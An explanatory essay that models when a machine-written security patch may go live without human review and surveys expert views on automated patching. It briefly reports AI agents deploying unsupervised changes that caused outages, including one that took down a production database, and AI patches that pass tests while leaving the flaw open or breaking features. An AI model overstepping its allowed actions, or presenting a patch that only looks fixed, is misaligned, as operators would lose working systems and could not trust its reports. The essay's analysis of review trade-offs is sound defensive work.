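# Weighing vulnerability exposure time against the harm of a bad automated patch

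## What happens between finding a flaw and fixing it

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner doesn't want, such as hand over files or run the outsider's commands. An exploit is input or code that takes advantage of the mistake, and a patch is a change to the software that fixes it. Patches can also fix ordinary bugs or add features, and *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, uses the word for all of these. Security patches differ from the others because someone may be working on an exploit while the patch waits.

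For most of the history of software, people wrote patches and decided when to install them. Machines can now do both, so a fix can exist before any person has looked at it. Whoever is responsible for the software then has to choose between applying the fix at once, which risks putting a bad change into a working system, and holding it for review, which leaves a known vulnerability open in the meantime.

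### One flaw, from discovery to repair

In a hypothetical example, a web server copies the name of the site a visitor requests into a block of memory with room for 256 characters, without checking the name's length. A longer name overwrites adjacent memory. This usually crashes the server, but an attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully may be able to run commands on the machine.

*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre that helps finders and software makers deal with such flaws, divides a flaw's life into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation (usually a patch), public awareness, and deployment. CERT/CC notes that phases sometimes come out of order or repeat, but the invented flaw goes through each phase once, in order.

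On day 0 an AI tool flags the copying code. This is only a suspicion, and most such suspicions don't lead to a confirmed flaw. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. To check the suspicion about the copying code, the person running the tool on the web server builds a proof-of-concept (PoC), an input that shows the flaw is real by triggering it. Here the PoC is a request with a 300-character site name, which crashes the server every time.

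On day 3 the finder sends the PoC privately to the maintainers, who look after the server's code, so that they can prepare a fix before attackers learn of the problem. The report then waits in a queue with other reports. AI tools have made these queues much longer. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) says that reports now arrive faster than many projects can handle, and cites the 423 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox in April 2026 alone.

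On day 11 a maintainer reproduces the crash and asks an AI model for a patch, which it produces in a few minutes. The exposure window begins then. This window, of length T, is the time a flaw stays exploitable while people review or test a fix, or while the fix waits for their approval. The server was no safer during the previous eleven days, but the window excludes them because there was no fix yet and so no choice about whether to apply it immediately or wait.

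A second maintainer reads the patch on day 18, asks for one change and merges it into the project's code. Users have nothing to install until day 25, when the project publishes a new version and a notice describing the flaw. Some fixes get stuck between merge and release. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses what Nisimi calls backport gaps, which are security fixes that are on a project's main branch but missing from a version people run. These gaps are a particular problem in open-source projects, because anyone can read the main branch.

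The notice on day 25 makes the flaw an n-day, which means that it is public and a patch exists, but every system that has not applied the patch is still vulnerable. A zero-day attack, by contrast, uses a flaw that defenders do not know about yet. According to Souppaya and Scarfone's guide, risk usually rises once a flaw is public, because attackers are then more likely to build exploits for it. The patch helps them, because they can compare the old version with the new one to find the faulty lines and work out an attack. That used to take skill and patience, but Laurente-Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that Google has found an AI framework that analyses security patches and generates exploits from them. According to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, the framework did this with no human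 in the loop.

Now the patch reaches an operator, say a hospital that runs the web server on forty machines. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) studied an Australian state health agency and the contractor that patched its 1,500 servers. Staff there had two days to learn of a new patch, and had to assess it by the end of the first week, test it by the end of the second and install it by the end of the fourth. If the invented hospital keeps to the same timetable, it finishes on day 53. T is then 42 days, 14 for the maintainers and 28 for the hospital, and attackers have the patch to study during the hospital's 28.

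That assumes everyone keeps to the timetable. At the Australian agency, 132 of the 232 closed tasks in the patching records ran late. The records cover jobs that somebody had raised at a patching meeting, so they probably overstate how often an ordinary patch runs into trouble and are more useful for showing where the delays occurred. Installation accounted for 54% of the delays, testing for 15%, and checks after installation for another 15%. The most common cause was people waiting for other people. Installing a patch often means restarting a machine, and the hospitals had to agree to the downtime. In one entry from May 2019, staff asked to move a server's patching slot because a full backup ran at the same hour, and five weeks later the business side had not answered.

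People spend little of this wait examining the patch. Letting patches skip approval would shorten T, perhaps by a lot, but the hospital would still need an hour when it can take the server down.

### Two approvals

Two parties said yes in the web server story, and their decisions are easy to confuse because people call both "approval."

When deciding whether to accept a change into the code, a maintainer considers whether it is right and whether the project wants to live with it. In *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, Kling (2026) explains why Ladybird, a new web browser, stopped accepting code from the public in June 2026. Maintainers become responsible for every change they accept, so they have to understand it, and it has to fit the rest of the design and survive later rewriting. A long, careful patch used to be decent evidence that its author had put in time and care, but Kling no longer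 thinks it is, now that AI tools can produce serious-looking work with little effort.

The hospital installed a finished patch on running machines. Most of its administrators will never read the code. They want to know whether the patch breaks anything they depend on, and when they can restart the machines without too much disruption. Souppaya and Scarfone list ordinary reasons to delay installation. The organisation may have to wait for a scheduled outage, or first update other software that communicates with the patched program. In regulated fields where human safety is at stake, the manufacturer may have to test and certify the update before customers may use it.

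CERT/CC makes the same distinction in its table of roles, where the vendor prepares the patch and only the deployer has a role in the deployment phase. The distinction is less clear when one company both writes and runs a service, because merging a patch can automatically start its installation, so one approval covers both decisions.

In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI had some part in about 80% of the code changes people now submit to SwiftTerm, a terminal emulator library. The early AI fixes de Icaza saw treated symptoms and were not worth merging, but over the past year they have started to address problems in roughly the right place. This is one maintainer's impression of one project, but it is consistent with the report by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*,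 that security patches written partly or wholly by AI are already entering codebases everywhere.

Automation is older on the operators' side. *An Empirical Study of Automation in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Jayatilaka and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 17 people who handle patching in Australian healthcare. The interviewees reported that tools patched about 1,200 of 1,800 servers automatically. Another 200 needed someone to supervise the job, and staff patched the remaining 400 by hand, often because no tool could detect whether a machine was free to restart. For desktop computers, the teams usually lacked the resources to test patches, so they relied on a staged rollout to 10% of the machines, then 30%, then the remaining 60%. Urgent patches had to be installed within 48 hours, and the interviewees wanted people in charge of that work because it fell outside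 the normal schedule.

Those tools were installing patches from outside vendors, whose engineers had presumably reviewed them. Unreviewed patching goes further by applying a machine-written fix to a live system or codebase before any person has approved it. A maintainer does this by letting a model's patch merge as soon as the automatic checks pass, and an operator does it by letting such a patch install itself overnight. A bad merge can reach everyone who installs the next release, while a bad installation stays on the operator's own machines. Both the maintainer and the operator must choose between leaving the flaw open while they hold the patch and trusting a patch that no person has approved.

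### Why passing the tests is not enough

Software projects keep regression tests, which check after every change that existing features still work and old bugs have not returned. OpenSSF advises developers to add a test for every vulnerability they fix. This is easy for the web server, since the request with the 300-character name can serve as the test. If the patched server builds, passes all the old tests and survives the PoC, it looks fixed, though these checks may not prove that it is.

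Suppose, though, that the model's patch refuses any name of 300 characters or more. The PoC no longer causes a crash and every test passes, but names of 257 to 299 characters still overflow the slot. Wheeler warns in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* about fixes like this, which cover a special case and not the whole vulnerability. Pogorelec (2026) similarly writes in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* that AI patching tools can stop a crash without fixing the bug behind it, and that benchmark scores often don't reflect the difference.

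A patch can also fail by blocking too much. *DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) gives an example from OpenSC, an open-source program for working with smart cards. One of its functions converts a name into a number and uses the number to pick a position in a list. Nothing checked that the number was within the list, so a name that converted into too large a number made the program write past the end and crash.

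The developers' patch added the missing bounds check. A wrong patch for the same flaw also added one, but it mishandles the conversion step that comes first. That step returns zero when it succeeds, and the wrong patch treats zero as a failure, so it rejects every name that converts properly. The crash goes away because the dangerous name is one of those rejected. The new bounds check is also off by one, but no valid name reaches it.

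| Input | Original program | Developers' patch | Wrong patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name that triggers the flaw | Crashes | Rejects the name | Rejects the name |
| Ordinary valid name | Creates the file | Creates the file | Rejects the name |

The wrong patch removes the feature, but it builds, stops the crash and passes the project's own tests, because none of those tests checked that a valid name still produces a file. It does as well on the tests as the correct patch.

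A plausible patch is one that passes its checks, whether or not it is correct. Sarker and Lahiri use the word more strictly. They also require the patched program to behave like the original on a set of harmless inputs, and they label the wrong OpenSC patch "functionally divergent". A clean fix closes the flaw completely, keeps the intended behaviour and adds no new flaw. Tests can reveal that a patch isn't a clean fix but can't prove that it is, because they cover only the cases somebody thought to write down. Published estimates of how often AI-written patches fall short vary widely.

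A person reviewing the OpenSC patch might well spot the reversed condition. But the reviewer has to be available and know the code, and the original flaw remains exploitable until the review is finished. Souppaya and Scarfone describe the same trade-off for operators. Installing a patch sooner gives attackers less time but raises the risk of breaking something, while testing first lowers that risk but gives attackers more time, and "still might miss problems". Anyone holding a machine-written fix that no person has read therefore has to ask whether waiting for review or installing a bad patch does more harm on average.

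## A decision model and the correctness rate it requires

System administrators faced this question long before machines wrote patches, because software vendors sometimes release bad ones. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold et al., 2002) argued that administrators who delayed, against the standard advice to install every security patch immediately, were often making a reasonable choice, and it tried to calculate how long they should wait. A model for machine-written patches can use the paper's method of comparing the harms of patching and waiting, but the paper's reason for waiting doesn't carry over.

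### Letting other users find the bad patches

Beattie and colleagues compare two expected costs on each day t after a patch comes out. An expected cost is a loss multiplied by the chance of suffering it, so a 10% chance of losing $1,000 counts as $100. The administrator should install the patch on the first day when

(chance the patch is bad × cost of recovering from it) + cost of installing it ≤ chance of a breach × cost of a breach

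A patch is good or bad from the day the vendor releases it, but people only learn which by using it. Each week without complaints makes it less likely that the patch is bad, but the chance of a breach goes up while the system stays unpatched.

If installing the patch takes almost no effort and a breach does C times as much harm as a bad patch, the rule simplifies to installing once the chance of a bad patch is at most C times the chance of a breach. Beattie and colleagues thought C was probably above one, because a bad patch may only require a reinstall, while after a break-in somebody also has to check that the restored data is safe. They admit that a bad patch can do more harm than a breach, for instance if it corrupts files for a year before anyone notices.

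To estimate how often patches were bad, they checked 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Of these, 24 had no patch to judge. Vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of the patches for the other 112, or 18%. In *Re: Microsoft and Security*, a mailing-list post, co-author Shostack (2004) rounds this to about one patch in six. Three of the revised patches also turned out to be faulty.

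A revision is only a rough sign of a bad patch. One Microsoft patch was harmless for four months, until a conflicting service pack came out, but the team counted it as bad for the full six months before Microsoft updated it. They may also have missed revisions that the catalogue didn't link to.

They had no comparable figure for breaches, and told administrators to measure the chance of one at their own sites. They advised anyone who couldn't do this to patch at 10 or 30 days, because the curve of resolved patch problems flattens around those points. That advice therefore uses only the bad-patch side of the inequality. *When should one apply security patches?* (2002), a summary on the Linux news site LWN, pointed out that the calculation would be different for a flaw that attackers were already using.

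Ten days also wasn't long enough to expose most of the bad patches. The median time before anyone announced a problem was 17.5 days, so at least 10 of the 20 bad patches had no announced problem on day 10. An administrator who waited ten days would at best have cut the chance of installing a bad patch from 18% to about 9%.

### The crossing point is usually the wrong day

Beattie and colleagues also wrote that total risk is lowest where the two risk curves cross. This is true of some curves, such as a/t and bt, but not in general. Suppose that, in thousands of dollars, the expected cost of a bad patch is 10e^(-t/5) if it is installed on day t, and the expected cost of a breach before then is 0.2t.

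| Day of installation | Bad-patch cost | Breach cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| 5 | 3.68 | 1.00 | 4.68 |
| 8.7 (curves cross) | 1.75 | 1.75 | 3.49 |
| 11.5 (lowest total) | 1.00 | 2.30 | 3.30 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 4.00 | 4.18 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 6.00 | 6.02 |

When the curves cross, waiting longer lowers the total cost because it reduces bad-patch cost by about $350 a day and adds only $200 a day in breach cost. The total stops falling when the two rates are equal, which here happens on day 11.5.

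The error in this example is only about 6% of the total cost, but it grows when attackers move quickly. If the breach cost rises by 3 a day instead of 0.2, the cheapest choice is to patch on day 0, for a total of 10. The curves cross a little after day 2, when the total is about 13. The crossing rule can never select day 0 if the breach curve starts at zero, so it is a poor guide to whether to patch immediately.

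The cost of installing the patch also moves the crossing, even though it shouldn't affect the choice of day, because an administrator pays it whichever day they choose. Adding a fixed $3,000 to the first example moves the crossing to about day 17 but leaves the cheapest day at 11.5.

### Later models of patch timing

In *Information Security Trade-offs and Optimal Patching Policies*, Ioannidis, Pym and Williams later modelled how an organisation should handle a steady stream of patches that arrive at random. Their model balances the secrecy of data against keeping systems running. In their simulations, military organisations tended to apply network patches on arrival because they were less sensitive to cost. Neither military nor financial organisations rushed patches to users' own machines, because unscheduled work there was too expensive.

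Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang, in *Security Patch Management*, add the vendor as a second player who decides when to release patches. According to Ioannidis and colleagues' summary, losses to society are lowest when the vendor's releases match the customer's patching schedule. *Optimal Policies for Security Patch Management* compares patching at fixed intervals with patching once enough severe flaws have accumulated. Which policy is better depends on the cost of setting up a round of patching and interrupting the business.

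These are mainly scheduling models. They are useful for the hospital with forty web servers, but they don't help much in deciding whether to trust a particular patch.

*Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) examines more than 350 real campaigns by 86 groups of professional attackers and works out which would have succeeded against five common Windows products under different update habits. Compared with an organisation that updated immediately, one that installed each new version a month late had 4.9 times the odds of being compromised, and one that installed it three months late had 9.1 times the odds.

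Those ratios depend on an assumption about timing. Di Tizio and colleagues knew only the month in which most events happened, so when an update and an attack fell in the same month, they had to assume which came first. If the update came first, the chance of compromise was 22% for updating immediately and 58% for updating a month late. If the attack came first, the chances were 58% and 64%, which removes most of the advantage of updating immediately.

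All of these percentages also assume that one of the groups does attack. If an organisation has a 1% chance of such an attack, waiting a month would raise its risk from 0.22% to 0.58%, on the more favourable assumption. The relative increase in risk from delay can therefore be large while the absolute risk stays small, and deciding about a patch requires knowing the absolute risk.

### Why a new patch is different

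Waiting for other users to try an update first is popular again. GitHub's Dependabot, a bot that proposes updates to the outside packages a project uses, has offered a "cooldown" since July 2025 that holds back new versions for a set number of days. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues found in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) that early adopters nearly always set one general delay, most often seven days. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains why three days is now the default. In September 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of several very popular packages, and the community caught them in about two hours, so a short wait would have been enough to avoid them.

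Cooldowns mostly defend against malicious releases, while Beattie and colleagues were worried about honest mistakes, but both approaches rely on somebody else installing first. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects to this, and Beattie and colleagues had joked in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everyone took it. One LWN reader made the same point in 2002. Another replied that some people will always install patches immediately, and that a test server can't replace them, because the developer has already tested the patch and the remaining bugs only show up in real use.

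A patch that a model wrote this morning for one company's server has no other users to report problems, so after a week in a queue it is as likely to be bad as it was on day 0. The breach curve still rises during that week, so total cost is lowest on day 0 unless somebody uses the time to examine the patch. Time that staff spend waiting for other people, as at the Australian health agency, only adds exposure.

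Once a project releases the patch publicly, other people start using it, and an operator can learn from their experience, as operators traditionally have. Before then, the owner's two main options are to apply the patch immediately or have someone review it first.

### How sure is sure enough

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, modeled the general form of this choice for a much less dangerous program, LookOut. It read a person's email, estimated the probability that they wanted to arrange a meeting, and could then open the calendar without asking. Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the program acted and whether the person wanted the calendar. Acting and not acting have equal expected value at a probability p*, and the program should act when its estimate is higher than p*.

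If acting brings a benefit G when it is right and does harm L when it is wrong, the expected benefit equals the expected harm when the probability of being right is p* = L/(L + G). If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the program should act only when the probability of being right is at least 90%.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), the same expression rearranged. For a patch, the benefit is the exposure the owner avoids by applying a good one, and the harm is the damage a bad one does.

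### The required correctness rate

The model covers one known flaw and one machine-written patch for it. If the probability that the patch is a clean fix is above the required correctness rate, q*, patching now leads to less harm on average than waiting for review.

The exposure comes first. Let λ be the rate of successful attacks per day, and assume that it stays constant during the exposure window of T days. The chance of getting through a very short stretch of time without a breach is 1 minus λ times the length of that stretch. Multiplying those chances together over the whole window gives e^(-λT), so the probability of at least one breach is

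p = 1 - e^(-λT)

When λT is small, p is close to λT, so doubling the review time roughly doubles the risk. If the attack rate changes during that time, for instance because someone publishes an exploit, the sum of the daily rates replaces λT. Multiplying p by the breach loss B gives the exposure loss, x = pB.

Suppose review is free, takes the whole window and is perfect, so a clean fix goes live at the end of the window. Waiting then causes harm x. Patching now causes no harm if the patch is a clean fix, which happens with probability q. Otherwise the owner suffers the bad-patch harm H.

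Whether the owner also suffers x depends on what sort of bad patch it is. The web server patch that refused only names of 300 characters or more would leave the flaw open, so the owner would bear the same exposure as if they had waited, plus H. Patching now would cost (1 - q)(H + x) on average. This is less than x when

q > H/(H + x), so q* = H/(H + x)

The wrong OpenSC patch was the opposite case, since it stopped the crash but broke a feature. With a patch like that the owner suffers H but not x, and patching now costs (1 - q)H. This is less than x when

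q > 1 - x/H, so q* = 1 - x/H

If x is larger than H, this is negative, and the owner should patch now even if the patch is likely to be bad, because a server that has lost a feature is then better than one open to attack.

### An invented server

Imagine a server where a breach would cost $2,000,000 and a bad patch costs $50,000 on average. All the figures here are made up. Review takes 14 days, and the attack rate is about 0.37% a day, so p is 5% and x is $100,000. If bad patches leave the flaw open, then

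q* = 50,000/(50,000 + 100,000) = 33%

Even a patch with a 50% chance of being right would easily exceed that threshold. If the same server were behind a firewall and the chance of a breach during review were 0.1%, the exposure loss would fall to $2,000 and q* would rise to 50,000/52,000, or 96%.

Suppose a patch has an 80% chance of being a clean fix. On the exposed server, patching now costs 0.2 × $150,000 = $30,000 on average, against $100,000 for waiting, so applying the patch without review is clearly better. Behind the firewall, patching now costs 0.2 × $52,000 = $10,400 on average, against $2,000 for waiting, so waiting for review is clearly better.

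It is often easier to start from q and work out how likely an attack must be to justify patching now. Patching now is the better choice when p is above (H/B) × (1 - q)/q, which is 0.625% for the 80% patch. The owner doesn't need a precise estimate of p, only whether it is above 0.625%.

Faster review raises q*, the correctness rate that unreviewed patches must meet. At the exposed server's attack rate, a one-day review instead of a 14-day one would cut p to about 0.37% and raise q* from 33% to 87%. A 28-day review would lower q* to about 20%. An organisation with a slow approval process therefore has more reason to skip review, even if its reviewers are excellent.

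The owner can also reduce the risk during the review. An LWN reader who had run security at a small internet provider recalled an attack that crashed Windows machines with a malicious packet. The provider blocked the packet at its router and could then wait to install Microsoft's patch until others had tried it. A filter that cut the hypothetical server's attack rate to a tenth would lower p to about 0.5% and raise q* to 83%.

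### When review is imperfect or costs something

Real reviewers miss things, and their time isn't free. Let s be the catch rate, the share of bad patches that review stops, and let R be the cost of the review. Waiting now costs the exposure loss, the review, and the harm from bad patches that get through anyway:

x + R + (1 - q)(1 - s)H

Patching now still costs (1 - q)(H + x) if bad patches leave the flaw open. The harm from patches that the reviewer would have missed appears on both sides, so it cancels. What remains is (1 - q)(sH + x) on one side and x + R on the other, which gives

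q* = (sH - R)/(sH + x)

With s = 1 and R = 0, this reduces to the earlier formula. For the server behind the firewall, a free review that catches half of the bad patches gives q* = 25,000/27,000, or 93%, compared with 96% for a perfect review. Charging $5,000 for that same review changes q* much more than halving the reviewer's accuracy does.

| Bad patches and review | q* when p = 5% | q* when p = 0.1% |
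|---|---|---|
| Flaw left open; perfect, free review | 33% | 96% |
| Flaw closed but a function broken; perfect, free review | 0% | 96% |
| Flaw left open; free review catches half | 20% | 93% |
| Flaw left open; review catches half and costs $5,000 | 16% | 74% |

The 74% figure depends mostly on the cost of review, R, and little on the risk of attack. If 20% of patches are bad and a reviewer catches half of them, each review prevents an average of $5,000 of harm, which equals its cost. Even a small loss from exposure during the review then makes it cost more than it saves. If the alternative is to apply the patch immediately and review it afterwards, the team pays R either way, so R doesn't affect the comparison.

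The model assumes that if the reviewer rejects the patch, someone has a good replacement ready by the end of the window. If the rewrite takes another week, waiting adds more exposure and q* is lower. The model also assumes that H includes any exposure after the window, because x covers only the T days of review. H therefore also covers the loss from false assurance, since an owner who thinks a flaw is closed will stop looking for it.

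There is also a lower threshold, below which a patch isn't worth reviewing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* has one too, since LookOut could act, do nothing, or ask the person what they wanted. *Abstain and Validate* (2025), a paper on which AI-written bug fixes to show developers, sketches formulas for the value of showing a patch but leaves their use for future work. Rearranged, the formulas imply that a patch is worth reviewing when its chance of being right exceeds the cost of review divided by the difference in value between a fixed bug and an unfixed one. If a review costs $1,000 and that difference is $50,000, the threshold is 2%. Between the two thresholds, the owner should wait for a reviewer.

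### Separating the kinds of harm

H lumps together several sorts of damage, and they don't all respond to review or exposure in the same way. Suppose that a share f of bad patches break intended behaviour, at an average cost F. A share o leave the flaw open, at an average cost L from false assurance after the window (L no longer has its earlier meaning). A share n add a new flaw, at an average cost N. The shares can add up to more than 1, since one patch can fail in several ways. Then

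H = fF + oL + nN

Only the patches that leave the flaw open also incur the exposure loss, so patching now costs (1 - q)(H + ox). With perfect, free review,

q* = 1 - x/(H + ox)

Setting o to 1 gives H/(H + x), and setting it to 0 gives 1 - x/H, so the two earlier formulas are the extremes of this one. With catch rate s and review cost R, the formula becomes 1 - (x + R)/(sH + ox), as long as reviewers are equally good at catching each kind of failure. If they notice a broken feature more easily than a new flaw, each part of H needs its own catch rate.

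For the invented server, suppose 60% of bad patches break something at a cost of $40,000, half leave the flaw open at a later cost of $20,000, and 10% add a new flaw that costs $160,000. The average cost of a bad patch is then $24,000 + $10,000 + $16,000, or $50,000 as before. With p at 0.1%, q* is still 96%. With p at 5%, q* falls from 33% to zero, because half of the bad patches would at least close the flaw. The kind of failure therefore matters much more when attacks are likely than when they are rare.

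The estimates of q and H must also use the same definition of a bad patch. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn about double counting in medicine, where doctors sometimes define a disease by the events that treatment is meant to prevent, so the same harm enters both the probability and the loss. With patches, the more likely mistake is to use different definitions for q and H. Strict code reviewers might judge 40% of patches bad, including many with faults that no user will ever encounter, while an incident log might show that patches that cause outages cost $200,000 each. Multiplying the two would greatly overstate the harm, since most of that 40% never cause an outage. If q comes from the strict review, H must be the average harm across all the patches the reviewers judged bad.

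### What the model leaves out

Nobody will know these inputs exactly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook that calculates the cost of human approval of AI agents' actions in a similar way, includes an exercise in which readers log one agent's actions for a week and estimate the quantities from the log. For patches, such a log could provide a decent estimate of the cost of review, but almost no information about a breach that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening.

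The formula can still be used when p is uncertain, but the owner has to average the possible values of p, not the thresholds they produce. Suppose the owner of the server thinks p is equally likely to be 5% or 0.1%. The average p is 2.55%, which makes x $51,000 and q* about 50%, so a patch with a 60% chance of being clean should go live now. Averaging the two thresholds would give about 65% and wrongly hold the patch back. Using the average p fails, though, if the inputs are correlated, for example if the flaws that attackers prefer are also the ones that models are least likely to fix correctly.

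The formulas also treat a 0.1% chance of losing $2,000,000 as equal to a certain loss of $2,000. That may be reasonable for a large company with thousands of servers. A small firm that a breach would bankrupt should probably give the breach more weight, which lowers q*. It should probably also give more weight to rare disasters caused by bad patches, because an average harm of $50,000 could come from one bad patch in a thousand that costs $50,000,000. Djulbegovic and colleagues handle unequal attitudes in medicine by multiplying the harm of treatment by a weight that reflects how much the patient minds it. A server owner can do the same, but has to choose the weight by judgement. An owner who minds self-inflicted damage twice as much as damage from attackers would replace H with 2H, which raises q* on the exposed server from 33% to 50%.

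Scale is the hardest omission to repair. The calculation covers one server, but a bad patch usually affects more than one. If the hospital installs the same bad patch on all forty of its machines overnight, all forty fail together, including the spare that staff would normally switch to. The total harm can then be much more than forty times the harm to a single machine. A breach can also spread, so B may need to be higher too. The textbook includes a term for how far errors propagate, but this model doesn't, so the owner has to adjust H by hand to count every machine the patch will reach before anyone can stop it.

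## Three views on whether a patch may go live without approval

The required correctness rate depends on numbers that nobody has agreed on. People who argue about approval rarely state the values they assume, even though their arguments work only if certain numbers are high or low. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the maintainer's approval with the operator's.

### Patching without approval

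The case for skipping approval is that approval can take too long. The people who give it have other work and nights off, while an attacker with a good AI model may need only hours to turn a public flaw into a working exploit. Waiting was an acceptable risk when writing an exploit took a skilled person days or weeks. If attackers no longer need that long, a week-long approval process guards against a bad patch but leaves the system vulnerable during the most dangerous week.

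Anthropic's security researchers advise administrators to install security updates faster and to turn on automatic updates "wherever possible". Their advice comes from a post, extracted on the link blog skybrian, about Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is unusually good at finding flaws. They describe exploits that the model wrote without help, starting from a flaw's catalogue number and the identifier of a code change.

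Several governments give similar advice. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects AI to uncover many old flaws, leading to a wave of patches. According to Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*, the agency wants organisations to switch on their suppliers' automatic hot-patching, which updates software without interrupting the service. National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’* describes the approach as "update by default". The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* recommends simplifying approval processes and automating deployment where feasible, with compatibility tests in an isolated environment first.

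The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2011, last updated 2023) says the protection from patching a flaw that attackers are already using "far outweighs" the impact of having to roll the patch back, which it considers unlikely. It also accepts that smaller organisations may skip testing and rely on rollback. Automatic updating is becoming a legal matter in Europe, where the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), lists automatic security updates, "with user controls where appropriate", among the requirements that manufacturers have to meet.

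Companies that sell security tools have a commercial interest in this argument. Ivan Milenkovic of Qualys, which sells vulnerability management software, says in ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery* that firms must prioritise ruthlessly and then fix most of what remains "at machine speed". Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, says more bluntly that it is time to take AI off the leash. Security Boulevard's *Autonomous Patching Has Arrived and it’s the New Cybersecurity Baseline* criticises teams that wait for multiple approvals, but says staff can still pause a patch or roll it back. This replaces prior approval with a later veto, which is useful only if someone notices the damage while it is still easy to undo.

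*Is Patching Dead?*, a SecurityWeek opinion piece by Danelle Au, a marketing executive at the security company Cylake, includes a question for company boards. Wendi Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor, asks how quickly the company has committed to patch if somebody publishes a flaw tomorrow along with a working AI-written exploit, and "who has the authority to invoke it without escalation?"

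In Whitmore's scenario, a person still gives the order but doesn't need approval from anyone more senior. Au suggests rehearsing an emergency to see how long the sign-offs take, since an approval that takes two hours on a Tuesday afternoon might take twelve at 2 a.m. on a Sunday.

The attack rate determines whether those ten extra hours matter. The exposed server in the earlier example has an attack rate of 0.37% a day. Assuming bad patches leave the flaw open, its q* is 99% if approval takes two hours and 93% if it takes twelve, so almost any machine-written patch should wait for approval in both cases. If attackers instead had a 50% chance of breaking in each day, q* would be 31% for the two-hour approval and 8% for the twelve-hour one.

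The case for patching without approval therefore depends on p, the probability of a breach during the exposure window. Fast exploit writing alone doesn't make p high. The AI framework Riley describes can turn patches into exploits by itself, but somebody still has to use the exploit against this particular server, and it has to work there.

The official advice also applies only to updates that a supplier has released. The agencies are therefore telling operators to drop the second of the two approvals, not to run a patch that no person has read.

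In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security researcher Schneier imagines a "self-healing network" in which AI agents scan all the software an organisation runs and patch flaws as soon as they find them, without waiting for approval, including flaws in software bought from vendors. Software licences would have to change first, because vendors currently control when security patches come out. Someone would also have to decide who is liable when a customer's own patch breaks the product. Schneier presents this as a very optimistic future and doesn't recommend it for today.

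### A person decides on every patch

People who want a qualified person to approve every patch usually argue first that the patches are often wrong. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) summarises a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet in which only 26% of AI-written patches for six difficult flaws were clean fixes. The researchers conclude that a generated patch is "a candidate, not proof that the vulnerability is fixed".

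They also sought advice from the companies whose models they had tested. Anthropic replied that models now produce patches faster than anyone can verify them. It recommended checking patches by running them instead of just inspecting the code, and keeping domain experts as the final reviewers "at current model capabilities".

Those last words make the advice temporary, because Anthropic is describing what to do with the models of mid-2026, and newer ones have come out since. The advice about running patches is also a problem for the view that an expert reading the changed lines is enough, since an expert who only reads might miss the same faults that the model missed.

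The best argument for the expert is that someone who knows the code also knows what the program is for, including things nobody wrote a test for. Schneier similarly doubts that AI will patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because patching often takes broader testing and understanding. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports that models got much better at finding and repairing flaws between 2024 and 2025, but still warns that a partial fix can be dangerous.

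Others worry more about outages. Techstrong Learning's *Should You Allow Fully Autonomous AI Remediation?*, the announcement of a webinar by the security company Theori, argues that letting an AI agent deploy code by itself breaks with decades of practice in managing changes. A patch to one part of a complex system can affect other parts. The announcement says that unsupervised agents have already caused real outages, though it doesn't name any. Theori has an interest here too, because it sells Xint, an AI tool that finds flaws and includes a human approval step. In TechNadu's *Vulnerabilities Can Be Found in Minutes*, Eric Doerr of the security vendor Tenable gives the example of an agent that tries to patch a system and takes down a production database.

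Theori answers the argument from speed by making approval faster. In *Xint’s Auto-Remediation Approach*, Leano (2026) says the company has cut the work from days or weeks to often less than 30 minutes of human time per fix. If approval took 30 minutes from start to finish, q* for the exposed server would be 99.7%, and it would still be 64% if attackers had a 50% chance of breaking in each day. There would then be little reason to skip approval.

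But a patch that takes half an hour to review can wait much longer for approval if the reviewer is asleep or has forty other patches to read first. A quicker review would have done little about the delays at the Australian health agency.

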